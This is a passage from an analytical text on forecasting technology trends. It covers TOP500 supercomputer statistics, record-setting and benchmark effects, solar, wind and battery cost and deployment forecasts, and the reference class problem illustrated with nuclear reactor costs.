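One reason is that centres now replace their machines far less often. Until about 2012, roughly 190 of the 500 machines were new on each list, enough to replace the whole list in 1.3 years. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new machines in November 2026, the fewest ever, and at that pace replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. The last machine on the list used to be roughly what a modest budget could buy that year, but now it may be what a modest budget bought several years earlier.

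### What a total is made of

A total is the number of items times their mean, T = N × m. Their growth factors also multiply, so a population that grows 1.5x per year in number and 1.4x per year in mean size has a total that grows 2.1x per year. If the number of machines doubles while each stays the same, the total doubles with no technical progress. Extrapolating a total therefore means forecasting both the number and the mean, and these forecasts can fail for different reasons.

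The TOP500 list always has 500 machines, so it can reflect growth in the number of supercomputers worldwide only indirectly. If there were 1,000 more machines just too slow for the June 2026 list, together they would add less than 2.66 exaflops, or 14% of the listed total. The list total is therefore a fair guide to the computing power of large machines, even though it is a poor guide to their number.

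A few extreme items can also shift a mean. In November 2017 the average machine on the list had 138,000 cores. About 40,000 of those came from a single Japanese computer, Gyoukou, which had 19.9 million very simple cores. It would have had almost no effect on the median.

Performance has become more concentrated in the same way. The ten fastest machines supplied about 30% of the list's total in November 2017 and 53% in June 2026. The total grew by about 43% a year over that period, but by about 37% if the ten fastest machines are excluded at each date. A single machine can also change the total noticeably. Between November 2025 and June 2026 the total rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops, and the new leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, accounts for 2.2 exaflops of that 3.75-exaflop increase.

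### Why the best improves when nothing else does

The fastest of many machines depends on how many there are. Let F(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen machine is no faster than x. If n machines are independent draws from the same distribution, the fastest is no faster than x only when all of them are, so

P(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ.

The median of the maximum is the x at which F(x)^n equals one half, or F(x) = 2^(−1/n). As n grows, that x moves further into the upper tail.

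Suppose the natural logarithms of the speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which means the speeds themselves follow a log-normal distribution. With 100 machines, F(x) has to be 0.9931. That point lies 2.46 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so the fastest machine is e^2.46, or 11.7, times as fast as the median one.

| Number of machines | Speed of the fastest, relative to the median machine |
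|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 45.2 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 machines roughly doubles the maximum, though the typical machine is no better. If this increase takes ten years, it alone raises the maximum by almost 8% a year. The effect is larger when machines differ more. With a standard deviation of 2, the same increase multiplies the maximum by more than four.

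Real supercomputers are not random draws, because governments decide to build the largest ones and look at what their rivals have. But when a field attracts more entrants, the calculation still helps estimate how much of the improvement in the best result comes from better technology and how much from more attempts. If the record rises while the median stays flat, that suggests the improvement comes from more attempts. This kind of growth slows unless the number of entrants keeps multiplying, because each tenfold increase in entrants raises the record by a smaller proportion than the one before.

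The speed of the last computer on a list of fixed length also depends on how many computers exist. If the world has 1,000 large computers, the 500th fastest is the median. If it has 5,000 with the same distribution of speeds, the 500th is at the bottom of the top tenth and, under the assumptions above, is 3.6 times as fast as the median. So the speed needed to enter the list can rise because more centres buy supercomputers, even if none buys a faster one. This threshold overstates progress if the number of supercomputers grows and understates it if owners leave the list.

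### Records move in steps

A record stands until someone beats it, so a plot of the fastest machine's speed over time looks like a staircase. Tianhe-2, a Chinese computer, led six lists in a row from June 2013 at 33.9 petaflops. Sunway TaihuLight, also Chinese, replaced it in June 2016 at 93 petaflops and led four lists, until 2018.

The growth rate depends heavily on whether the window opens at the front of a step or at the back:

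| First list in the window | Leader's speed | Growth a year to June 2026 | Growth a year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 (Tianhe-2's first) | 33.9 petaflops | 38% | 36% |
| November 2015 (Tianhe-2's last) | 33.9 petaflops | 48% | 46% |
| June 2016 (TaihuLight's first) | 93 petaflops | 37% | 35% |
| November 2017 (TaihuLight's last) | 93 petaflops | 45% | 42% |

Moving the start by seven months, from November 2015 to June 2016, cuts the annual growth rate from 48% to 37%. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 52-fold increase and the second a 24-fold increase. The end date matters too. LineShine set its record in June 2026 and still led in November, so the last column spreads the same growth over five more months, and every rate in it is lower.

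The fairest way to measure the leader's growth is from the first appearance of one record to the first appearance of another. The two windows that do this give 38% and 37%. The 45% in the first table of growth rates is too high because its window starts late in one record's time at the top and ends when another record had just appeared. The total is much less sensitive to the start date. Starting in November 2016 instead of November 2017 lowers the total's growth from 43% to 42% and the leader's from 45% to 39%. The total then grows faster than the leader, so the leader appeared to grow faster in the first table because of the choice of start date.

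Fitting a regression to every list doesn't fully solve this problem, because a machine that leads for three years enters the data six times. Fitting only the lists on which the record changed is better, but leaves fewer data points. Another solution is to follow several leading items instead of one, as researchers do when they fit trends to the ten largest AI models.

If the distribution of machine speeds never improved, the nth machine built would set a record with probability 1/n, and 1,000 machines would produce only seven or eight records, with longer and longer gaps between them. Records that keep arriving at a steady pace therefore suggest either real improvement or a number of attempts that is growing very fast. A long gap between records is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems. Tianhe-2 led for three years, but its successor was nearly three times as fast.

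Konyukhov and Moskovsky tested how well the different series can be extrapolated by fitting trends to the lists from June 2013 to November 2022 and comparing the forecasts with the next three lists. By June 2024, the forecast was 19% too high for the leader, 74% too high for the median of the top class and 18% too high for the last machine, but only 5% too high for the median of the base class. They conclude that medians are more reliable than extremes.

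Two more years of data support their claim about the leader. Their formula puts the leader at 3.7 exaflops in November 2026, 70% above LineShine. It puts the last machine at 3.3 petaflops, 15% above the actual 2.86 petaflops. The comparison is not quite even, because they fitted the leader with a straight line, which cannot show a slowdown, but allowed a curve for the base class and the last machine.

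### The best on which benchmark

The frontier also depends on the task. LineShine leads on HPL but came fourth in June 2026 on HPL-MxP, a version of the test that lets machines do much of the work with less precise numbers and still reach an accurate answer. Hardware built for AI is very fast at such arithmetic, but LineShine has no accelerator chips. Its HPL-MxP score was 3.6 times its HPL score, compared with 9.6 times for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced.

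| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.20 exaflops (1st) | 7.9 exaflops (4th) |
| El Capitan | 1.81 exaflops (2nd) | 16.7 exaflops (1st) |
| Frontier | 1.35 exaflops (3rd) | 11.4 exaflops (3rd) |
| Aurora | 1.01 exaflops (4th) | 11.6 exaflops (2nd) |

In June 2026, the HPL record rose by 22% and the mixed-precision record didn't change. Someone forecasting computing power for AI should have ignored the new HPL leader. SoftBank's CHIE-4 ranked 21st on HPL but seventh on the mixed-precision test, where its score was 24.4 times its HPL score.

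A third benchmark, HPCG, puts more strain on a machine's memory. LineShine also leads on HPCG, but its score of 22 petaflops is one percent of its HPL score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that ranks ninth on HPL, ranks third on HPCG.

Strohmaier and colleagues doubt that a different benchmark would change the long-run trend much. They compared the fastest machine of each year with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding performance on a real scientific problem. From 1993 to 2014, the prize winners' performance grew 1.85x per year and the HPL record 1.89x, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms. The correlation is high mostly because both series rose more than 100,000-fold, but the nearly equal growth rates are good evidence that HPL tracked useful performance over those two decades. The evidence is weaker for the years since. Lower precision speeds up one machine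 3.6-fold and another 24-fold, so a shift in what buyers want can make the two trends diverge.

The record sometimes rises without a new machine. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives El Capitan a remeasured score of 1.809 exaflops, up from 1.742. This four percent increase is small compared with the gain from a new generation of hardware, but someone fitting a trend to two consecutive lists would see it as half a year's progress.

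### Machines that owners do not list

Owners choose whether to run the benchmark and submit the result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that do not take part. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) described China as having several exascale-class machines but no longer participating. Seven months later LineShine entered the list in first place, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls it "a previously unlisted system". A record can therefore enter the list later than it was achieved.

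Machines missing from the list make its total too low, but they distort its growth rate only if the missing fraction of the total changes. China had 202 machines and 35% of the list's performance in November 2017. By November 2026 it had 18 machines, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Nobody outside knows how much of that decline is due to secrecy. If the list was complete in 2017 but a fifth of the world's supercomputing power was missing from it in June 2026, the true total would have grown by 47% a year instead of 43%.

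Omissions affect the three series differently. A single omission can make the top speed too low, if the missing machine is the fastest. The total falls by the combined speed of the missing machines, minus that of the slower ones that take their places. The speed of the last machine on the list is least affected by a single omission, because the 501st machine is almost as fast as the 500th, but it falls steadily if hundreds of owners don't list their machines.

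Commercial AI is probably the largest gap in the list now. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, reports that owners of private AI clusters see running HPL as a distraction. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects the record low in new machines with AI data centres buying up the hardware. The growth rates fit that account, since the HPL record rose by 35% a year from June 2024 to June 2026, while Epoch AI's record for the computing capacity of a single AI data centre grew 3.3x per year from August 2024. Part of the difference comes from the metric, because Epoch AI counts equivalents of an AI chip and HPL counts 64-bit arithmetic. But most of the largest AI sites are also absent from the list. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the 27 new machines of November 2026 that the world was building fewer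 large computers, when it was building more.

### Which series to extrapolate

The frontier is the right trend for estimating when the first machine will reach 10 exaflops. Starting from LineShine's debut, growth of 37% a year would reach that speed in spring 2031, and growth of 48% would reach it in spring 2030. The later date is the better estimate because it uses the record-to-record rate. Neither date is precise to the month, since the record will pass 10 exaflops in a jump whose timing depends on when one government or company builds the machine.

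At a growth rate of 20% a year, the last machine on the list would need about 37 years to reach LineShine's present speed. A university planning its next computer therefore learns more from the median or the entry threshold than from the fastest machine, and it should use the trend for the rank it wants to hold. Since 2017, staying around 100th has required growth of almost 40% a year, about twice the rate needed to stay 500th.

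A forecaster who needs the total should project the number of machines and their mean size separately wherever the data allow it, and check which machines the data omit. The TOP500 total can support a forecast for publicly listed scientific computing but not for the world's computing as a whole, because much of the recent growth has been in data centers whose owners never submit a score.

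## Choosing stock or flow, and the world or single countries: solar, wind and batteries

The combined speed of the TOP500 machines is a stock, the amount that exists at a given time. A forecaster can also follow the flow, the amount added in a given period. A forecast can look like growth or stagnation depending on which one is used, and the best-known example is solar power.

### Flat additions and growing capacity

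The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a World Energy Outlook every year with scenarios for each source of energy. For several years the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted the solar scenarios against what happened. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on Jonathan Koomey's website, each baseline scenario kept annual additions of solar capacity at about their current level. Additions then rose, the IEA raised its starting point to match, and the next scenario was flat again.

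The IEA's 2015 outlook projected that annual solar additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to an analysis in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The baseline in its 2018 outlook showed solar demand declining steadily to 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). By October 2025, the IEA expected nearly 600 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity that year (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025).

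Capacity keeps growing even when annual additions stay flat. Suppose the world has 2,000 GW of solar panels and adds 600 GW in the coming year. If it keeps adding 600 GW a year, capacity rises in a straight line. If capacity instead grows by 30% a year, the first year is the same, but additions then grow by 30% a year too.

| | Capacity, flat additions | Growth that year | Capacity, 30% growth | Additions that year |
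|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2,600 GW | 30% | 2,600 GW | 600 GW |
| Year 5 | 5,000 GW | 14% | 7,426 GW | 1,714 GW |
| Year 10 | 8,000 GW | 8% | 27,572 GW | 6,363 GW |

If annual additions stay flat, capacity quadruples in ten years. A newspaper could correctly report either that solar capacity will quadruple or that the solar market has stopped growing. A grid operator needs the stock figure, while a panel maker needs the flow, because flat additions give it no reason to build another factory.

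The choice between additions and capacity also affects how large a forecast's error looks. If capacity does grow by 30% a year, the flat forecast for year five is 65% too low for additions but only 33% too low for capacity, because capacity includes the 2,000 GW that existed at the start. A fair comparison of two forecasters' records therefore uses the same measure for both.

The flow can be measured gross or net of retirements. Some new panels replace old ones, so gross additions can keep rising after capacity has levelled off. Solar's share of electricity grows more slowly than its output whenever total demand is rising. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable.

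### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA presents the outlook's scenarios as what would follow from certain policy assumptions, not as forecasts. Its Current Policies Scenario, for instance, includes only policies and regulations already in place. If governments later increase their support for solar, additions will exceed those in the scenario even if the model was sound.

This defence explains part of the gap, but commercial analysts trying to predict the market also forecast too little. In 2019 BloombergNEF forecast 124–157 GW of installations for 2021 and later raised the range to 160–209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, but by 2021 the industry had installed about 135 GW in a year.

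A review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar growth were far too low. Total demand changes slowly, so a forecaster who assumes little change will usually predict it well.

The IEA's latest forecasts and scenarios again show nearly flat annual solar additions. In October 2025 it forecast about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2025 to 2030, or 600 GW a year on average. It expected additions to dip slightly from 2026 to 2028, citing slowdowns in China and the United States. In the two scenarios of its 2025 outlook, additions average 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Under current policies, pv magazine reported, additions stall at around the 2024 level, largely because grids have difficulty absorbing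 more solar power.

The agency's record is a reason to doubt these figures, but a flat forecast will eventually be right. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their current exponential rates, so growth has to slow before then.

### Projected and actual solar costs

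An error about additions spreads to costs, because producers usually cut costs as they gain experience. The standard model is the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. With c for unit cost and z for cumulative production,

c = a·z^(−ω), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−ω).

An exponent ω of 0.4, for example, gives a learning rate of 24%.

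*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared projected solar costs with actual ones for 2010 to 2020. The 2,905 projections came from nine teams that run integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate and inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The teams projected that the installed cost of a solar system would fall by an average of 2.6% a year, and all projected declines of less than 6%. The actual cost fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline leaves 77% of the original cost, a 6% decline leaves 54% and a 15% decline leaves 20%.

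Way and colleagues attribute much of the gap to limits that the modellers imposed. Many of these models include an experience curve, but the modellers also set a floor on costs and a cap on how fast solar can spread. Without such limits, the models tend to project an implausibly fast switch to solar. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors.

Assuming slow deployment can produce a similar gap without any floor. With a learning rate of 24%, cost falls by 15% a year if cumulative production doubles every 20 months, but by only 2.6% a year if each doubling takes a little over ten years. A modeller who uses the right experience curve but forecasts flat additions will therefore project costs that are much too high.

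The alternative that Way and colleagues propose resembles Farmer and Lafond's random walk, with experience in place of time:

ln cₜ − ln cₜ₋₁ = −ω(ln zₜ − ln zₜ₋₁) + uₜ + ρuₜ₋₁.

Here u is a random shock and ρ is the fraction of last year's shock that carries over, which they set to 0.19 for every technology. They estimate ω and the typical size of the shocks from past data, choose a path for future production and calculate a range of possible costs. Researchers had already tested the method by making forecasts from past dates, as Farmer and Lafond did with theirs. In about 6,000 such forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

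The resulting ranges are wide. If the world moves quickly to clean energy, the 95% interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Way and colleagues still estimate about an 80% chance that such a transition would cost less than continuing to rely on fossil fuels.

The method forecasts costs for a given level of production, and Way and colleagues chose the production paths themselves. They describe the fast path as plausible but subjective. They also accept that experience does not directly cause costs to fall, but accompanies things that do, such as research. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, argues more broadly that analysts often apply learning curves uncritically.

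Past data do little to show whether costs fall with production experience or with time, because the two models diverge only once production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per MWh if costs keep falling with time, and $12–15 if they follow production in plausible decarbonisation scenarios.

### Module price, installed cost and the cost of electricity

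"The cost of solar" can mean the price of a module (a finished panel), the cost of a complete installation or the cost of the electricity. Installed cost adds the balance of system, which includes wiring, labour and permits. The levelised cost of electricity then spreads all spending over the plant's output:

levelised cost = (I·C + O) / Y,

where I is the installed cost per kilowatt, C the fraction of it that investors must recover each year, O the yearly running cost and Y the electricity that each kilowatt produces in a year.

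Suppose a solar plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, of which $260 pays for modules. Investors need a return of 8% a year, annual running costs are 1% of the installed cost, and each kilowatt produces 1.2 MWh a year. These figures are close to recent averages in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data. The electricity costs (80 + 10) / 1.2 = $75 per MWh. If module prices halve, the installed cost falls to $870 and electricity to $65, a drop of only 13%. If higher interest rates also raise the required return to 10%, electricity costs $80, more than before modules became cheaper.

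How well one cost stands in for another depends on whether the costs of the components fall at similar rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that solar modules and the rest of the solar installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. Wind turbines have become only 4% cheaper a year, and the rest of a wind farm has not become cheaper. They suggest that bigger turbines lowered the cost of wind power but are harder to install.

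When one part of a cost falls and another does not, the total falls more and more slowly. Suppose a turbine costs $700 per kilowatt and everything else costs another $700. If only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year, the total falls by 2% in the first year. After 20 years the turbine costs $309, and the total is falling by only 1.2% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to reach about $43 per MWh in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35.

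This is in tension with the 2022 paper, which Farmer co-wrote and which rejected cost floors for lack of evidence. The new floor is better supported than the old ones because it is based on a component whose cost has stayed flat for almost three decades. But it is still an extrapolation, and it will be wrong if builders learn to standardise the installation of wind farms.

The gap between trend forecasts and integrated assessment models has also narrowed. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 newer scenarios and found that wind costs largely agreed. For solar, 85% of the scenarios lay above their median forecast, mostly because the modellers had started from outdated costs. Correcting the starting values brought most of the scenarios close to the median.

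Learning rates also depend on which cost is measured. *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar* (Bolinger, Wiser and O'Shaughnessy, 2022) calculated the levelised cost of individual American plants, removed influences unrelated to learning, and found learning rates of 24% for solar and 15% for wind. Past studies had often used installed cost, but the US Department of Energy notes in a summary that experience can also improve operating costs, financing and output. For example, longer blades might raise a wind farm's installed cost by 10% and its output by 30%. An experience curve for installed cost would show a 10% increase, although the electricity had become 15% cheaper.

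Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant long-term trend in average output per kilowatt within countries. They attribute the apparent worldwide rise mainly to new countries entering the data.

Their paper also contains an example of how much the choice of scale can matter. It credits China with only about 0.05% of the total decline in the cost of solar power. Solar electricity has become about 10,000 times cheaper since 1957, and all but the last tenfold fall came before 2006. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute about half of that last fall to China. China's share is tiny in dollars because almost the whole dollar decline happened when solar cells were extremely expensive. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use for trends, the last tenfold fall is a quarter of the total, so China's share is about 12%. Neither figure is a good guide to China's role since 2006, the period that matters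 most to a forecaster.

### Counting energy density as well as price

The usual metric for batteries is the price per kilowatt-hour of storage, which leaves out other improvements, such as gains in energy density (how much energy a battery holds for its size). Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined records of price, market size and performance. Their estimates of the improvement rate were considerably higher when they counted energy density as part of the service a battery provides.

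Suppose, for example, that the price of a battery per kilowatt-hour falls by 10% a year while the energy it stores per litre rises by 5%. If buyers value storage in proportion to its energy per litre, the price of the combined service (storage and compactness) changes by a factor of 0.90 / 1.05 = 0.857, a fall of 14% a year. After ten years, the price per kilowatt-hour is 35% of its starting level, and the price of the combined service is 21%.

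The faster rate suits a phone maker, who has little room for a battery. Someone storing solar power in a field has plenty of room, so the simple price is the better measure. But the past trend in that price may understate how fast it could fall for such a buyer, since manufacturers put part of their effort into making batteries compact. Ziegler and Trancik suggest that batteries designed for stationary use might get cheaper faster, though they say confirming this would take detailed engineering models of cost.

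Splitting a cost into its components, which helped with wind, can also produce inaccurate forecasts. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2019 forecast that treated the raw materials of lithium-ion batteries separately from manufacturing. It predicted that packs of a common type containing nickel and cobalt would cost $170–201 per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Cobalt prices then dropped, and the actual average was $146. The forecasters had extrapolated metal prices from a very short price history.

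The average for electric cars was lower still, at $128, because manufacturers were switching to cheaper lithium-iron-phosphate cells. Those cells store less energy per litre, so the switch makes the price per kilowatt-hour fall faster but energy density rise more slowly.

### The world total and its countries

A global series works well for module prices because manufacturers sell modules worldwide. Installation costs differ between countries, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found that these differences fade over five to seven years. Deployment is more local because it depends on each country's grid, land and politics. Forecasters disagree about whether to extrapolate the world total or start from single countries.

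Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, started from countries. They fitted S-curves to the records of 60 of them, using the logistic function

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k the initial exponential growth rate and t₀ the inflection point. The curve is steepest at the inflection point, where it rises by kL/4 a year. If wind power starts out growing at a rate of 0.3 and its ceiling is 20% of a country's electricity, its share rises by at most 1.5 percentage points a year.

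Among countries that seemed to have passed this point, onshore wind's growth had typically peaked at 0.8 percentage points of the electricity supply a year, with the middle half of countries between 0.6 and 1.1. Countries that started later had not reached higher peaks. In some climate scenarios, solar must add more than 3.3 percentage points a year worldwide, and Cherp and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult for the world as a whole even to match the fastest national growth.

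The world total can hide such peaks, because new countries keep joining. In this invented example, solar capacity in gigawatts doubles worldwide every year until year five:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| Country B | | | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Country C | | | | 20 | 42 | 60 |
| Country D | | | | | 40 | 75 |
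| World | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 225 |

Growth slows in every country from its second year on. In country A it falls from 100% a year to 5%, and in B from 150% to 25%. The total keeps doubling because another large country starts in each of years three to five. In year six no new country joins, and world growth drops from 100% to 41%, although nothing unusual has happened in any country. Someone who extrapolated the total would have forecast 320 GW for year six.

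Real countries may not follow such tidy curves. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the national method on data after 2019, when Cherp and colleagues' records ended. Nearly all the countries that had supposedly peaked went on to exceed their fitted maximum. Solar growth above 2 points a year should have been rare, but the highest rate by 2022 was 3.3 points.

Part of the problem was how the method selected countries. It counted a country as past its peak if deployment exceeded half the fitted ceiling, but a few slow years can lower that ceiling. Finland's wind power passed the test before 2010, failed it from 2011 to 2017 and passed again from 2018. The sample therefore tended to include countries in a temporary lull and exclude those growing quickly.

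Baumgärtner and colleagues also tried the method on mobile phones, whose spread is almost complete. The median national peak growth was below 2% of the population a year using data up to 1995, but 13.3% using the full record. The 1995 estimate was low because the few countries that seemed to have peaked had barely begun adopting mobile phones.

Cherp's group has since changed its model. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) find that national growth departs from ideal S-curves. After take-off, growth accelerates only briefly, until the technology supplies around 3% of electricity. The share then rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year over a long period, with spurts and lulls. The group thus concedes that a slowdown may be temporary, which was a large part of the criticism. It still treats peak growth in the leading countries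 as a reliable upper bound for the world, although the mobile phone test gives reason to doubt that such peaks are reliable early on.

A second paper from the group turns national records into a world forecast. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues simulated 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries each, some with a single growth spurt per country and some with two. They trained a machine-learning model on these worlds to predict global growth from incomplete national records, then fed it real data up to 2015:

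| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit to the world total | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic fit to the world total | 5% | 1.5% |
| National model, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

Both fits to the world total missed badly, in opposite directions. An earlier exponential extrapolation in Farmer and Lafond's paper, offered with caveats, had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy in 2027. That is now out of reach, because solar supplied 5.3% of electricity in 2023 and electricity is only part of energy use.

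The national model's success is somewhat less impressive than it looks in the table, because Jakhmola and colleagues tried several versions and kept the one that performed best for each technology. But the model also did better than simpler methods for nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones, which makes a lucky fit less likely. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that industry forecasts based on actual projects are usually more accurate for periods of less than five years.

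The model, which is built from national records, gives a median solar share of world electricity of 12.3% in 2030 and 20.8% in 2050, with a 50% chance that the 2050 share will fall between 14.5% and 28.9%. The IEA is known for underestimating solar, but its Stated Policies Scenario now puts solar above the model's 75th percentile.

That twofold range for 2050 is about as narrow as anyone should expect. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) tested S-curve forecasts on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The best method, which used a more flexible curve than the logistic, was typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when forecasting decades ahead for a technology at only 5% of its eventual use.

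## Choosing which technologies to compare with

A forecaster who estimates solar power's growth rate or forecast error from other technologies has to choose a group to compare it with, called the reference class. S-curve forecasts of canals and mobile phones were typically right to within a factor of two, but this is a guide to the accuracy of solar forecasts only if solar power belongs in the same group. Solar power can also be grouped with semiconductor products, power stations or subsidised industries, and each group has its own typical growth rate and forecast error.

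### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. An insurer who wants to know a man's chance of dying this year can look up the death rate for men of his age, for people with his illness or for people in his trade. These rates differ, though all are correct. More data would make each rate more precise but would not show which one to use.

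Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works for an insurer with millions of records, but narrow classes of technology have few members. For example, only two American nuclear reactors have been built from start to finish this century, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Reichenbach's advice also doesn't determine which class to use when two narrow classes overlap and nobody has statistics for the overlap.

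Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that other definitions of probability don't avoid the difficulty. If probability is a personal degree of belief, for instance, people can hold any consistent beliefs, but the theory doesn't help them decide which to hold. Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, a forecaster who gives the chance that a reactor's cost will double should make it conditional on the reactor belonging to a stated class.

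The reference class problem is milder for someone who makes many predictions at once. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical methods can minimize the problem across the whole set, although they can't determine which class is right for any one case.

### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people usually predict how a project will go from its plan, and are too optimistic. They recommended first asking how similar projects had turned out, an approach now known as the outside view. Kahneman gave the example of a team that expected to write a school curriculum in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, one member recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

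Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned this advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner collects past projects of the same kind, works out the distribution of their cost overruns and adds enough to the new budget to give a chosen chance of staying within it. In the figures Flyvbjerg prepared for the British Department for Transport in 2004, half of past rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million, this meant a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. The line eventually cost £776 million. One bad result can't refute an 80% forecast, but it suggests that a tram dug into the streets of an old city may not have belonged with other rail projects.

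The usual objection is that people pick the class that suits them. The cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected for 66 technologies show how much room they have. Suppose a company has invented a new kind of battery that costs $100 per unit, and a forecaster wants to know what it will cost in ten years:

| Reference class | Members | Average change in cost per year | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
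| Electronic hardware | 4 | −30% to −44% | $0.30 to $2.70 |
| Chemicals with falling costs | 39 | −1% to −11% | $30 to $90 |
| Energy technologies with falling costs | 4 | −4% to −10% | $37 to $67 |
| All energy technologies | 10 | +14% to −10% | $37 to $367 |

A battery is arguably a chemical product, an energy technology and a piece of hardware. An investor seeking funds will favour the top row.

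Forecasters have three main ways to guard against a poorly chosen reference class. They can use several classes and report the spread of forecasts, which is honest but may give a range too wide to act on. They can set a rule for which technologies belong in the class before looking at growth rates, although in a well-known field they will often know those rates already. Or they can back-test the classes by checking which would have given the best forecasts in the past. Back-testing is the most convincing of the three, but it needs many cases.

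### Nuclear reactors and the choice of countries

For years, the standard studies of nuclear construction costs covered the United States and France. Together, these studies included 157 reactors, or 26% of all those completed, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power* (Yip, Lovering and Nordhaus). *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) estimates that the last American plant cost seven times as much per unit of capacity as the first, after adjusting for inflation.

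Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that construction costs also rose substantially in France, despite centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation. Grubler called this rise in costs as builders gained experience "negative learning". The French case seemed to rule out bad management alone as the explanation for rising costs in the American programme.

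The estimated rise in French reactor costs depends on the accounts used. An earlier estimate put the cost of reactors built after 1990 at 3.5 times that of reactors from 1974. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used figures that the French state auditor published in 2012 and found that the last unit cost only 1.5 times as much as the first. Over 16 years, the higher estimate works out to a rise of 8% a year and the lower one to 2.6%.

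In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. The paper's summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, reports that costs had risen much less in many countries than in the United States and had fallen in South Korea. Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, concluded that costs depend more on a country's policies and institutions than on the technology. (The institute is an environmental research group that favours nuclear power.)

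China was not in the sample. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that costs there had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly level since. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, drew on both datasets. The table applies the various estimates to an imaginary country whose first reactor costs $5,000 per kilowatt:

| Reference class | Cost of latest reactors, relative to the first | Estimates from | Forecast for a late reactor, per kilowatt |
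|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 to 10 times | Escobar Rangel and Lévêque; Liu and colleagues | $35,000 to $50,000 |
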